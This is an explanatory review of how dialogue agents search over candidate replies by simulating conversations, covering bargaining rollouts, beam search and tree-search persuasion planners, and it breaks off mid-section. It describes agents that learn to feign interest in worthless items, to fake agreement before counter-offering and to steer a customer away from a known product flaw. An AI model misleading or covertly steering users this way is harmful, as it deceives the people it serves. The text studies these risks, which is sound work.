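# Search-based response selection by dialogue agents and the risk of manipulation

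## What it means for an agent to search over its replies

In search-based response selection, a dialogue agent, such as a chatbot, generates several possible replies, scores each by its expected result and sends the one with the highest score. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example, a program that bargained with people over books, hats and balls and chose its messages by simulating how the bargaining would end. The method can make an agent more useful, because a reply that looks unpromising now may lead to a good result later. It can also favour replies that mislead, particularly where the listener knows less than the agent.

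Take an online shop whose assistant has one job, which is to sell the $90 headphones on the customer's screen. A customer asks whether they would be good on a noisy train. The shop's returns records, which the assistant can read and the customer cannot, show that commuters often send this pair back because engine rumble comes straight through. The assistant drafts three replies and predicts what each would lead to (the percentages are invented):

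| Candidate reply | Predicted reaction | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| "Not really. They let engine rumble through." | The customer says thanks and looks elsewhere. | 10% |
| "They're our best seller this month, and buyers love the comfort." | The customer sounds pleased, then asks about trains again. | 35% |
| "How long is your journey?" | The customer says an hour each way. The assistant praises the soft ear pads and the battery, and the noise never comes up again. | 55% |

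The assistant asks about the journey.

A search over replies has five parts. The conversation so far is everything both sides have written. A candidate reply is a message the agent could send next. The listener's reaction is what the listener says or does in response. The agent can't observe this reaction before sending, so it has to predict it, often with a second language model that acts as a simulated listener. The objective is the outcome the agent selects for. Look-ahead depth is the number of future turns the agent predicts before it chooses a reply.

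Of these, the objective is the easiest to overlook, because someone sets it once and the customer never sees it. If the shop had told the assistant to maximise the chance that the customer still owns the headphones in a year, the assistant might have chosen the blunt reply about rumble. Some objectives are also harder to measure than a sale or a bargaining score, because many conversations don't end with such a number. *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent* (2022) instead uses a learned estimate of how likely the conversation is to reach its goal.

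### Three ways to pick a reply

The simplest agent sends the first reply it generates. If its language model was trained to imitate people, that reply will tend to be what a person would probably have said. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that such a model usually gives a deceptive message a low probability, because the people in their training data were mostly honest, but that the same message may earn a high reward. Imitation therefore preserves some of the honesty of the people imitated, and choosing among drafts by their expected outcomes weakens that protection. Some protection remains because the agent can only send a reply it has drafted, but the more drafts it makes, the more likely they are to include an unusual one.

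An agent can instead draw several candidate replies and send the one that looks best now. This method is called best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates. It ordinarily scores each reply as it stands, by how helpful or appealing it seems. On that score, the best-seller line would probably beat the question about the journey, which doesn't appear to sell anything.

Look-ahead selection scores a reply by its predicted effect on later turns. Given the conversation so far, *h*, an agent using immediate selection sends the candidate reply *r* with the highest score *S*(*h*, *r*). An agent using look-ahead selection sends the *r* with the highest expected value of *R*(*h*, *r*, *f*), where *f* is a possible continuation and *R* scores the whole conversation against the objective. The expectation is over the continuations the agent predicts. Researchers call one simulated continuation a rollout.

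*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this second formula as a reward for training a writing, coding and mathematics assistant. It cuts the continuation off after *w* future turns, so with *w* = 0 the formula becomes immediate scoring. The paper argues for looking ahead because turns that are good individually may not make a good conversation. An assistant can draft a fine introduction on request, and later a fine conclusion, but leave the user with an article whose parts don't fit together. Asking about tone would have prevented this. In the paper's document-editing test, windows of one to three turns outperformed the immediate rewards tested. In a study with 201 people, the resulting assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

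This is a benign use of look-ahead. As in the headphones case, the agent asks a question that gains nothing immediately but helps later. The two cases differ in whose goal the question serves and in what the later turns leave out. Search depth also matters in itself, though. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that optimising over a long horizon gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. For example, a recommender system cannot addict anyone in a single step, but it might over many steps.

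### The same preference without a search

Training can make an agent favour the replies that search would have picked, even if the agent doesn't search. Lewis and colleagues built one bargaining agent that simulated outcomes before each message and another that sent its first reply. They trained the second by reinforcement learning, in which the program holds practice conversations and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Against an opponent that only imitated people, the trained agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10, close to the simulating agent's 7.3 and well above the 5.4 or so that the imitator got playing against itself. But the trained agent had learned to prefer replies that worked on its practice partner, and against real people it scored lower than the imitator, 4.3 points to 4.7, and reached fewer deals.

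*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) shows the transfer even more directly. A model writes competing sales pitches for a product, twenty simulated customers vote, and the winning pitch becomes a training example. After training, the model writes a single pitch without any customer votes. One version used a small Llama model that also learned to predict the customers' comments. The trained model won about 56% of contests against the original, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The rise was small, but it happened even though nobody asked the model to misrepresent the product.

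Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards End-to-End Learning for Efficient Dialogue Agent by Modeling Looking-ahead Ability*, trained a dialogue model to predict several future turns internally while producing the next one. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, raises the possibility that firms could select messages before any customer is involved, by testing many on simulated consumers and keeping the most effective. The forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that training on naive customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if no one intends to build a persuasive system.

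An instruction alone can be enough to make an agent steer users' choices, without any search over replies. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly designated as sponsored. When the researchers told a chatbot to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% of participants picked one, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles first. The chatbots were standard models with a prompt, and no procedure compared alternative replies. Someone judging whether an agent is safe therefore has to ask what its training rewarded and what its instructions say, as well as whether it runs a search.

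### Who knows what

Private information means decision-relevant facts that one party knows and the other doesn't. Usually both parties have some. The agent tends to know more about the product, or about a text the listener hasn't read, such as a long contract it is summarising. Listeners know more about what they can afford, what annoys them and what they want the product for. Wu and colleagues give each of their simulated users a private goal that the assistant has to draw out.

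In the bargaining game, both players could see the items, but each saw only their own point values. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their programs showed interest in an item worth nothing to them, then later gave it up as though making a concession. Nobody had designed this tactic. It depends entirely on private information, since an opponent who knew the item was worth nothing to the program would not see giving it up as a concession.

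The agent's objective can also be private. Salvi and colleagues report that only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot was pushing towards sponsored books noticed any bias. The headphones customer is in a similar position, and the conversation makes the imbalance worse. The assistant learns more about the customer's needs by asking about the journey, while the customer learns nothing about the returns records or the assistant's objective.

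### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is the broadest of these words. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also uses a broad sense of persuasion, which includes rational persuasion as the kind that has transparent goals and works through facts and reasons the listener can examine. Telling the customer about the rumble is rational persuasion, even though it loses the sale.

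Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. It doesn't require a false statement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The best-seller line works the same way. A customer who asks about trains and hears about popularity and comfort will probably take that as a yes, although the assistant's own records suggest the answer is no.

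Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what it is. An influential definition, from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), is that manipulation is hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly affecting people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware. On this definition, deception is one of several kinds of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a newer version, in which an AI system manipulates a user when it covertly steers them towards an objective hidden from them.

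A customer can know an agent's objective without seeing how it steers the conversation. Suppose the shop adds a banner saying that its assistant is there to sell this pair. The newer definition no longer fits, because the objective is disclosed, but the customer still can't see that the conversation is drifting away from the rumble. Disclosure also may not change what people choose. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, and the drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant.

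The hidden-influence account also leaves out some familiar tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard *not* to notice, yet people ordinarily call them manipulative. If the assistant truthfully tells the customer five times that only two pairs remain, it conceals nothing, so this would not count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account. It could count under an account of manipulation as pressure short of coercion, which the entry also discusses.

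Carroll and colleagues offer four axes in place of a single definition:

- **Incentive:** whether influencing people in this way increases the reward a system receives in training.
- **Intent:** whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective.
- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the attempt.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves the person worse off.

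They find problems with all four. Intent is usually the hardest to establish because an ordinary language model's planning, if it does any, is hidden. Search makes intent easier to establish. Under one test they describe, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and had none with a higher expected value according to its own model of the world. An agent that drafts three replies and sends the highest-scoring one meets that test almost by construction. But it intends the sale. The assistant may have predicted a purchase without ever representing the customer's false belief about trains, and whether that amounts to an intention to mislead is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar case, an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps those that raise purchases. Possible answers range from denying that manipulation needs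 intent to faulting the designer for taking too little care.

Definitions also differ on whether manipulation requires harm. Suppose the customer's train turns out to be quiet, and she loves the headphones. Under a definition that requires harm, she was not manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues would distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on how things turn out. They note that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A disappointing pair of headphones would probably not meet that threshold.

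From here on, manipulation means influence that works by misleading people or going around their judgement, regardless of intent, harm or whether the listener noticed. This definition lets a tester compare what the agent said with what its records contained, without first settling what a program can intend or waiting for somebody to get hurt. Carroll and colleagues warn that any definition without intent can include accidental behaviour, but this is less of a concern for an agent that systematically picks its replies by their results. Under this definition, the best-seller line is manipulative even if the customer ends up happy. The question about the journey is not manipulative on its own, but it becomes part of a manipulation if the assistant uses the answer to keep the conversation away from the rumble. A reviewer who saw only that one message could not tell whether this was happening.

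## Simulating the rest of the conversation before replying

Lewis and colleagues introduced the rollout method for dialogue in a bargaining program. Before each message, the program drafted ten candidate replies, simulated five complete conversations from each, and sent the reply whose conversations earned the most points on average. Go programs already planned in a similar way. According to Facebook's announcement of the work, *Deal or no deal? Training AI bots to negotiate*, nobody had applied such planning to language because a speaker has far more possible moves than a game player. The program kept the search manageable by first drafting a small set of candidates.

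### The bargaining game

The two players divide five to seven items. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. Once a player signals that they have a deal, each separately records who gets what, and both score 0 if the records conflict. After ten turns, the players may give up and score 0 each.

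These rules happen to suit feigned interest, because an item that is worth nothing to the agent must be worth something to the partner.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these conversations between crowd workers, who reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. They trained a neural network to model both players' messages word by word, given one player's values, so it could write the agent's messages and predict the partner's replies. Another component predicted the final division of the items from the finished conversation.

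### From drafts to expected points

On each of its turns, the program does the following:

1. It samples ten candidate replies from the network, each a complete message that a person in its position might plausibly send.
2. It continues the conversation from each candidate until the two sides settle, with the network writing both sides. It does this five times per candidate, which makes fifty simulated conversations.
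3. It predicts the deal at the end of each simulated conversation and works out what that deal is worth to the agent.
4. It averages the five results for each candidate and sends the candidate with the highest average.

After the partner's real reply, the program searches again from the new position.

As before, *h* is the conversation so far, *r* a candidate reply and *f* a possible continuation. The program estimates the expected reward of *r* from five sampled continuations, *f*₁ to *f*₅:

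*V*(*r*) = ⅕ × Σⱼ *v*(*d*ⱼ) × *p*(*d*ⱼ | *h*, *r*, *f*ⱼ)

Here *d*ⱼ is the deal the network predicts at the end of continuation *f*ⱼ, *v*(*d*ⱼ) is the number of points that deal gives the agent, and *p* is the probability the network assigns to it. The formula includes the probability because mismatched records score 0. A 9-point deal with a probability of 80% therefore counts as 7.2 points.

The program has to predict the partner's replies without access to the partner's values, so its simulated partner responds roughly as an average crowd worker would, given the conversation so far.

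### One turn worked by hand

Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and four balls. To the agent, each hat is worth 3 points, each ball 1 and the book nothing. The partner offers the agent both hats, worth 6 points, and wants to keep the rest. The agent drafts three replies. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that it runs four rollouts per reply and that every predicted deal is certain. The numbers are invented.

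| Candidate reply | Points in the four rollouts | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Deal." | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| B: "I need the hats and three of the balls." | 9, 9, 0, 9 | 6.75 |
| C: "I really want the book, and both hats." | 9, 9, 8, 5 | 7.75 |

Reply B works in three of the four rollouts, and in the other the partner walks away. With reply C, the agent later gives up the book and asks for balls in return. It ends up with both hats and three balls in two rollouts, and both hats and two balls in another. In the last rollout the partner bargains harder, and the agent gets one hat and two balls.

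The agent sends C because the simulated conversations that began with C tended to end well. In those conversations, the agent happened to give away the worthless book, which lost it no points. The program doesn't store a plan to concede the book, and no step of its calculation represents deceit, which nobody asked for.

The choice depends on very few samples. If the partner had walked away in C's first rollout, C's mean would have been 5.5 and the agent would have sent B.

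An agent that only imitated people would probably have sent A. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to agree than to make a counter-offer, so any one wording of agreement tends to have a high probability. In *Deal of No Deal?*, a set of slides for a talk on the work, Lewis gives an example in which the partner offers one book and wants everything else. Thanking the partner for a great deal averages 2 points over two rollouts, while demanding all three hats averages 7.5.

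### What happened with people

Lewis and colleagues compared four systems. The first imitated the crowd workers. The second was the imitator after reinforcement learning had improved its score, the third was the imitator with rollouts added, and the fourth combined reinforcement learning with rollouts. Each system bargained with crowd workers and with the imitator, which served as a simulated partner. The researchers told the workers they were talking to other people, and few seemed to realise otherwise.

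In this table each pair of scores gives the system's average first and its partner's second, with failed negotiations counted as 0.

| System | Points with simulated partner | Deals reached | Points with people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 / 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 / 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 / 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% |
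| Both | 8.3 / 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% |

With the simulated partner, the combined system had the highest score and the highest rate of agreement. With people, its agreement rate fell from 94.4% to 57.2%. When it did reach a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1, but so many negotiations ended without a deal that its overall average was slightly below the imitator's. Its human partners also scored lower, averaging 4.2 points overall, compared with 5.8 for people who faced the imitator.

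Rollouts alone look better. The system that used only rollouts had the highest average score with people, 5.2, and its partners scored only 0.4 points lower than those who faced the imitator. Most of the damage in this experiment came from reinforcement learning, alone or combined with rollouts.

Lewis and colleagues attribute the lost deals to differences between people and the simulated partner. People often preferred 0 points to giving in to a stubborn opponent, but the simulated partner rarely did, so repeating a demand looked like a good tactic. One of Lewis's slides shows the program sending "I will take the balls and hat" four times, while the person asks whether it is reading their messages and finally refuses a deal. In the worked turn above, B beat A because only one simulated partner in four walked away. If half had, B would have averaged 4.5.

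The machine test also flattered the plain rollout system. Its opponent was the same network that it used to predict its opponent's replies.

Facebook's announcement describes the best agent as having matched human negotiators, because it got the better deal about as often as the worse one. That compares the agent with the people it bargained against. Both sides did considerably worse in these conversations than two people bargaining with each other, who averaged 6.0 points each.

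Looking ahead doesn't have to mean fewer agreements. *Towards End-to-End Learning for Efficient Dialogue Agent by Modeling Looking-ahead Ability* describes a network that Jiang and colleagues trained on the same 5,808 conversations, using whether each had ended in a deal as one training signal. With people, it reached a deal 77.42% of the time, compared with 67.74% for a version without look-ahead or that signal. The comparison with the 2017 results is loose, since the networks and the human testers were different. Still, it fits the idea that the objective did more harm than the look-ahead, because the 2017 team optimised for points and Jiang's team optimised for agreement.

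### How much of the deception came from search

Lewis and colleagues argued that deceptive messages are rare under imitation but can earn a high reward. Search makes an agent more likely to find one. Suppose that in some situation 2% of the imitator's drafts are deceptive. An agent that always sends its first draft will deceive 2% of the time. If it writes ten independent drafts instead, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is deceptive, and the agent will send a deceptive draft whenever it scores best.

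The paper's evidence that this happened is weaker than its argument. It doesn't count the cases of feigned interest or compare their frequency across the four systems. The example it prints comes from the system that combines rollouts with reinforcement learning, so it can't separate their effects.

It is also less clear-cut than the invented case above. Only the two hats were worth anything to the agent, at 5 points each. It first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books that were worth nothing to it. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats, and it scored 10 to the person's 6. The result would have been the same if the agent had asked for just the hats at the start and the person had agreed, so it is hard to say whether the feint gained anything. The person wasn't entirely candid either, and dismissed the ball as worth nothing when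 it was worth 2 points to them.

The paper states that the agents learnt to deceive. Lewis's slides are more cautious and call the models "apparently deliberately deceptive".

The best evidence of a link with search comes from *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), a follow-up on the same game. Some of its models presented a new demand as a summary of what the two sides had already agreed. For example, after being offered two hats, a model might reply "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". Yarats and Lewis saw this only in models that used rollouts, although they too give no count.

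Lewis and colleagues had already suggested an explanation for a similar behavior, in which a program opened with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, messages that began this way usually came near the end, and the partner rarely went on arguing. The network therefore predicted that an offer was more likely to succeed if it began with an agreement. This inference was reasonable for crowd workers, who usually meant it when they said "deal", but it became unreliable once a program chose the word for its predicted effect. Human partners found the behavior frustrating.

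Current language models may also write more deceptive drafts than the 2017 imitator did. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tested eight models in four kinds of dialogue, including this bargaining game. The models deceived in about 26% of turns, even though their prompts gave them seemingly benign goals and no procedure searched over their replies. If each of ten independent drafts had a 26% chance of being deceptive, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was. The real figure is probably lower, because drafts for the same turn tend to resemble each other. But a designer can't assume that most of the drafts in a search will be honest, as was roughly true in 2017.

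### Drafts that differ in meaning

Comparing ten draft messages is of little use if they all make the same offer. Yarats and Lewis found that messages sampled from such networks were often paraphrases of each other, so they had their program choose several distinct intentions first and then write one message for each. Against a version without rollouts (simulated continuations of the conversation), ordinary rollouts raised the average score from 5.08 to 7.81, and distinct intentions raised it to 8.41.

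This version also did well with people, averaging 7.45 points, compared with 6.64 for people paired with each other. Yarats and Lewis report scores, language ratings and conversation lengths for these tests but no agreement rates, so it isn't clear whether the program had stopped driving partners away.

Later researchers applied the same method to newer models and other goals. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) uses the 2017 sampling procedure unchanged, with a fine-tuned language model and an estimated reward. In *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), Baruch, Butman and colleagues used rollouts only during training, to improve a counselling agent that helps people stop smoking or lose weight. A simulated patient answered each candidate reply, the conversation continued for up to five more steps, and a scoring model rated the result. The best and worst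 replies became a training example.

Once trained, the counsellor replies without searching, so users don't wait for simulations. Baruch and colleagues report that training with look-ahead gave the highest and most stable scores. However, GPT-3.5 played the patients, rated the candidate replies and graded the final tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model.

### Looking ahead for a likely conversation

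An agent can also look ahead without trying to maximise a score. In *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov, Lee and Cho (2019) chose replies that led to the most probable conversations. They were working on small talk, which has no score, and were concerned that a reply that is likely on its own can still lead to an odd conversation.

Ordinary beam search builds a sentence word by word and keeps only the most probable partial versions, say the best ten. Kulikov and colleagues extended it across turns. The agent first finds ten probable replies. A partner model then writes ten responses to each, which makes a hundred two-message sequences, and the agent keeps the ten most probable. It repeats this for a set number of turns and sends the first message of the best sequence. The score of a sequence is

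*S*(*r*, *f*) = log *p*(*r* | *h*) + log *p*(*f* | *h*, *r*)

The first term measures how likely the reply is, and the second measures how likely the messages after it are. The method looks for the single most probable continuation, whereas a rollout agent averages the rewards of several sampled continuations.

In one example, the partner asks whether the agent likes a radio programme. When the agent picks the most probable single reply, it talks about loving music and asks what kind the partner likes. With one turn of look-ahead, it answers the question instead: "i do. i like to dance."

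People who chatted with the agents rated them from 0 to 3. After correction for generous and harsh raters, the agent without look-ahead scored 1.67. Looking one turn ahead raised the score to 1.80, and looking four turns ahead raised it to 1.98, but at eight turns it fell to 1.86. The training conversations averaged fewer than seven turns, so eight turns of look-ahead went beyond what the model had learned to predict. Considering more candidates without looking ahead lowered the score, to 1.45 with a hundred candidates, because the most probable ones were often short and generic.

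Kulikov and colleagues call the gain from look-ahead significant, but it is only a little larger than the combined uncertainty. With about 50 conversations per setting, the scores were 1.67 and 1.98, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.19. Conversations between two people scored 2.66.

In the bargaining turn, this kind of look-ahead would probably pick A, since accepting an offer is common and the conversation after it is predictable. A feint would have no advantage unless people often used it. But this protection depends on the training data. If a model is trained on transcripts of pushy salespeople, the most likely conversation may well be a pushy one.

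### What better partner models added

Kulikov and colleagues also varied the information they gave the partner model. Each speaker in their conversations had a short invented persona, with lines such as "I have two dogs". They gave one partner model no persona, another the agent's own persona in place of the partner's, and a third the partner's real persona.

| Turns of look-ahead | No persona | Agent's own persona | Partner's real persona |
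|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 1.72 | 1.86 | 1.64 |

Having a persona seemed to help, mostly at two turns, whether or not it was the correct one. Kulikov and colleagues suggest that even a wrong persona makes the predicted replies more specific, and that their network was too weak to benefit from the right one.

A more capable model can learn about its partner from experience. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate with the same opponent over many rounds. Before each message, their agent generated five strategies and wrote a message for each. It then simulated the rest of the negotiation against a second language model, which imitated the opponent based on the earlier rounds. The simulations became more accurate as the record of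 earlier rounds grew.

In tests with three families of models in four roles, this method had the largest average gain over plain prompting in 11 of the 12 combinations, though some of the margins were well within the uncertainty. When a Qwen model played the buyer, the gain was 10.04 on the paper's reward scale. The gain was 1.60 without brainstorming, and 4.06 when a model judged the five drafts without simulating anything.

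Liu and colleagues also proved that, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the error in a predicted reward is at most the sum of the partner model's errors over the partner's remaining turns. The model's error on a turn is the largest gap between the probability it gives to any set of replies and the true probability. With errors of up to 0.05 on each of four turns, a prediction could be off by as much as 0.2. In the worked example, C led B by one point out of ten, or 0.1 on this scale, so errors of that size could put the wrong reply first.

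They also deliberately biased their partner model, instructing it to assume the best outcome for the agent when the opponent's response was uncertain. This encourages the agent to try bold moves, and over repeated rounds it can learn which ones fail. An agent that meets each customer only once can't learn this from that customer, and the same bias would make it overrate the aggressive demands that drove people away in 2017. Liu and colleagues tested their method only against other language models, so they couldn't observe whether people would have walked away.

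## Tree search over conversations and what it costs

The 2017 bargaining program gave every candidate reply the same number of simulated conversations, even when the first few had gone badly. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs made famous, grows a tree of possible continuations and spends more simulations on the branches that have done well so far, so it can compare plans several turns long.

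Earlier dialogue planners combined tree search with neural networks trained for a particular task. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, replaced the trained networks with prompts to ChatGPT. Their planner, GDP-ZERO, tries to persuade people to donate to Save the Children. ChatGPT proposes the next move, writes both sides of the simulated conversation and estimates how close the listener is to donating.

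GDP-ZERO searches over dialogue acts, which are kinds of message, and then chooses the wording. The seven acts are a logical appeal, an emotional appeal, an appeal to the charity's credibility, a question about what the listener knows about or thinks of the charity, a request for a donation, a greeting, and a category for everything else.

### One search, step by step

Each simulation has four steps:

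1. Selection. Starting from the current conversation, the planner moves down the tree, at each position taking the dialogue act with the highest selection score (given below), until it reaches a position it hasn't explored.
2. Expansion. It asks ChatGPT 15 times which act should come next and turns the answers into probabilities. It adds one to every act's count, so that no act ends up with a probability of zero.
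3. Evaluation. It adds a direct question about donating to the simulated conversation and samples ten answers from the simulated listener. A refusal counts as −1, a negative reaction as −0.5, a neutral one as 0, a positive one as 0.5 and a donation as 1. The average is the value of the position, *v*.
4. Updating. For every act on the path it has just taken, it adds one to the number of visits, *N*, and moves the average value, *Q*, towards the new result: *Q* ← *Q* + (*v* − *Q*) / *N*.

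The selection score of act *a* at position *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

where the sum runs over all the acts *b* available at that position, and *c* is a constant that Yu and colleagues set to 1. The first term favours acts that have worked. The second favours acts that the planner has rarely tried. The Go version of this rule also multiplies the second term by the prior probability of the act, which GDP-ZERO computes in the expansion step, but the formula printed in the paper leaves it out.

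Suppose there are only three acts and the planner has tried them nine times in all (the numbers are invented). The square root of 9 is 3.

| Dialogue act | Average value | Times tried | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 0.40 | 6 | 0.40 + 3/7 = 0.83 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 + 3/3 = 1.10 |
| Question about the charity | −0.20 | 1 | −0.20 + 3/2 = 1.30 |

The planner tries the question next, although it has the worst average, because one trial is weak evidence. If this simulation comes out at 0.6, the question's average rises to 0.20 and the planner will try it again. If it comes out at −0.6, the average falls to −0.40 and the planner tries the emotional appeal next. As the trials add up, the second term shrinks and the planner increasingly chooses by average.

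When the simulations run out, GDP-ZERO picks the act it has visited most often from the current position. That act has kept its score over many trials, so the score is less likely to be due to luck than a high average from a single trial. By then the planner has already written several messages for that act, and it sends the one whose simulated continuations had the highest value.

### Why the tree stores acts and leaves out the wording

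An emotional appeal can lead to almost any reply, unlike a move in Go, which always has the same result. If the planner stored just one reply in the tree, every plan below that point would depend on it. For example, if the simulated listener said she already volunteers for the charity, the planner would work out how to persuade a volunteer, even though the real listener has probably never heard of the charity.

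GDP-ZERO uses what game researchers call open-loop search, in which the tree stores only sequences of acts, such as an emotional appeal followed by a request. Each time the planner passes through a position, it writes new messages for both sides, until it has three versions to draw on. The value of a sequence is an average over several possible conversations.

Not storing fixed messages in the tree accounted for most of the planner's benefit. In one test, ChatGPT compared each system's replies with those a human persuader had written. It preferred GDP-ZERO's replies 91.1% of the time and those of ChatGPT without planning 87.2% of the time. When Yu and colleagues made the tree store fixed messages, GDP-ZERO's figure dropped to 88.1%. With Codex, an older model, it dropped from 45.5% to 39.2%.

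The search tree shows a reviewer which tactics the agent considered, but little about the content of its messages. A credibility appeal has the same label whether it cites the charity's real achievements or invented ones. The planner then picks the wording based on predicted donations, without checking whether it is true.

### The charity tests

Yu and colleagues took 154 turns from 20 recorded conversations and had both GDP-ZERO and plain ChatGPT write a reply for each turn. ChatGPT then judged which reply was more likely to win a donation.

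| Simulations per reply | Time per reply | Win rate against plain ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 s | 50.7% |
| 10 | 36 s | 50.9% |
| 20 | 75 s | 53.2% |
| 50 | 740 s | 59.3% |

With ten simulations or fewer, planning made no visible difference. Five simulations aren't enough to try all seven acts once. The results also depended on the starting value of an untried act, which was 0 in the runs above. With ten simulations, raising it to 0.25 lifted the win rate to 57.8% without taking more time, and raising it to 0.5 gave 53.0%. Repeated runs varied by one to three points, so some of these differences may be noise.

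The judge was also unreliable. Given two identical replies, ChatGPT chose the one listed first 95% of the time, so the researchers shuffled the order. It also tended to choose longer replies.

Yu and colleagues then had crowd workers chat with one of three systems and rate it. GDP-ZERO used ten simulations, so it took about 35 seconds to reply. Plain ChatGPT chose the act it ranked most likely and wrote a message for it, and the third system chose acts by rules that experts wrote. The workers knew they were talking to a chatbot. The ratings run from 1 to 5, except for the donation probability, which runs from 0 to 1.

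| Average rating | GDP-ZERO (40 people) | Plain ChatGPT (35) | Expert rules (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 4.38 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Raised my intention to donate | 4.30 | 3.77 | 4.08 |
| Manipulative | 2.29 | 2.96 | 2.64 |
| Donation probability | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

So the planner that searched for replies likely to lead to donations seemed more convincing and less manipulative. This may be because GDP-ZERO asked for money less often than plain ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often after that, and people may well see an early request as pushy. The ratings are only weak evidence that the planner manipulated less, because people can't report influence they didn't notice. About half of the 216 participants are also missing from the ratings, mostly because they didn't finish the survey. The difference in donation probability was not statistically significant.

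Planning helped most with reluctant listeners. In the recorded conversations, GDP-ZERO's reply won 70.6% of comparisons when the listener had just reacted negatively, and 59.3% when the reaction had been positive. Yu and colleagues suggest that looking ahead helps the planner cover all of a person's concerns. But a planner that wore people down would produce the same pattern. GDP-ZERO's value estimate measures only willingness to donate, so it can't be used to distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method would work equally well for a scam.

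### What a search costs

For plain rollouts, the number of messages the agent has to generate for one reply is

*K* + *K* × *M* × *L*

where *K* is the number of candidate replies, *M* the number of rollouts for each candidate, and *L* the number of further messages in each rollout. With ten candidates, five rollouts and eight further messages, that makes 10 + 400 = 410 messages, of which the listener sees one. Scoring the fifty finished conversations comes on top. An agent that speaks ten times in a conversation generates 4,100 messages.

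Doubling all three numbers increases the computation needed for the search almost eightfold. Each message also takes more computation as the conversation grows, because the model has to process everything said so far.

This search compares alternatives only for the next message. Comparing ten options at each of the agent's next three turns would mean 1,000 sequences, before allowing for different answers from the listener. Tree search makes such planning practical by leaving most of the sequences unexplored. GDP-ZERO also reduces computation by asking about a donation partway through the conversation instead of simulating it to the end. But each simulation still needs 15 proposals for the next act and ten simulated answers, so fifty simulations require 1,250 of these short outputs, plus the messages themselves.

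The delay depends on how many messages can be generated at once. If each message takes two seconds, generating 410 of them one after another takes nearly 14 minutes. But rollouts don't depend on each other, so an operator with enough computers can run all fifty in parallel. The agent then waits only for its draft and the eight messages that follow, or about 18 seconds, though the operator still pays for all 410 messages.

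Tree search is harder to speed up in this way, because each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to decide where to go.

### Nested rollouts

Some newer planners get better results by simulating far more. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that gives each dialogue act a weight instead of building a tree. The planner simulates a whole conversation, drawing each act at random, with heavier acts more likely. It then shifts the weights towards the acts in the best conversation so far and repeats the process.

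If *w*(*a*) is the weight of act *a*, the probability of drawing it is

*P*(*a*) = e^*w*(*a*) / Σ e^*w*(*b*)

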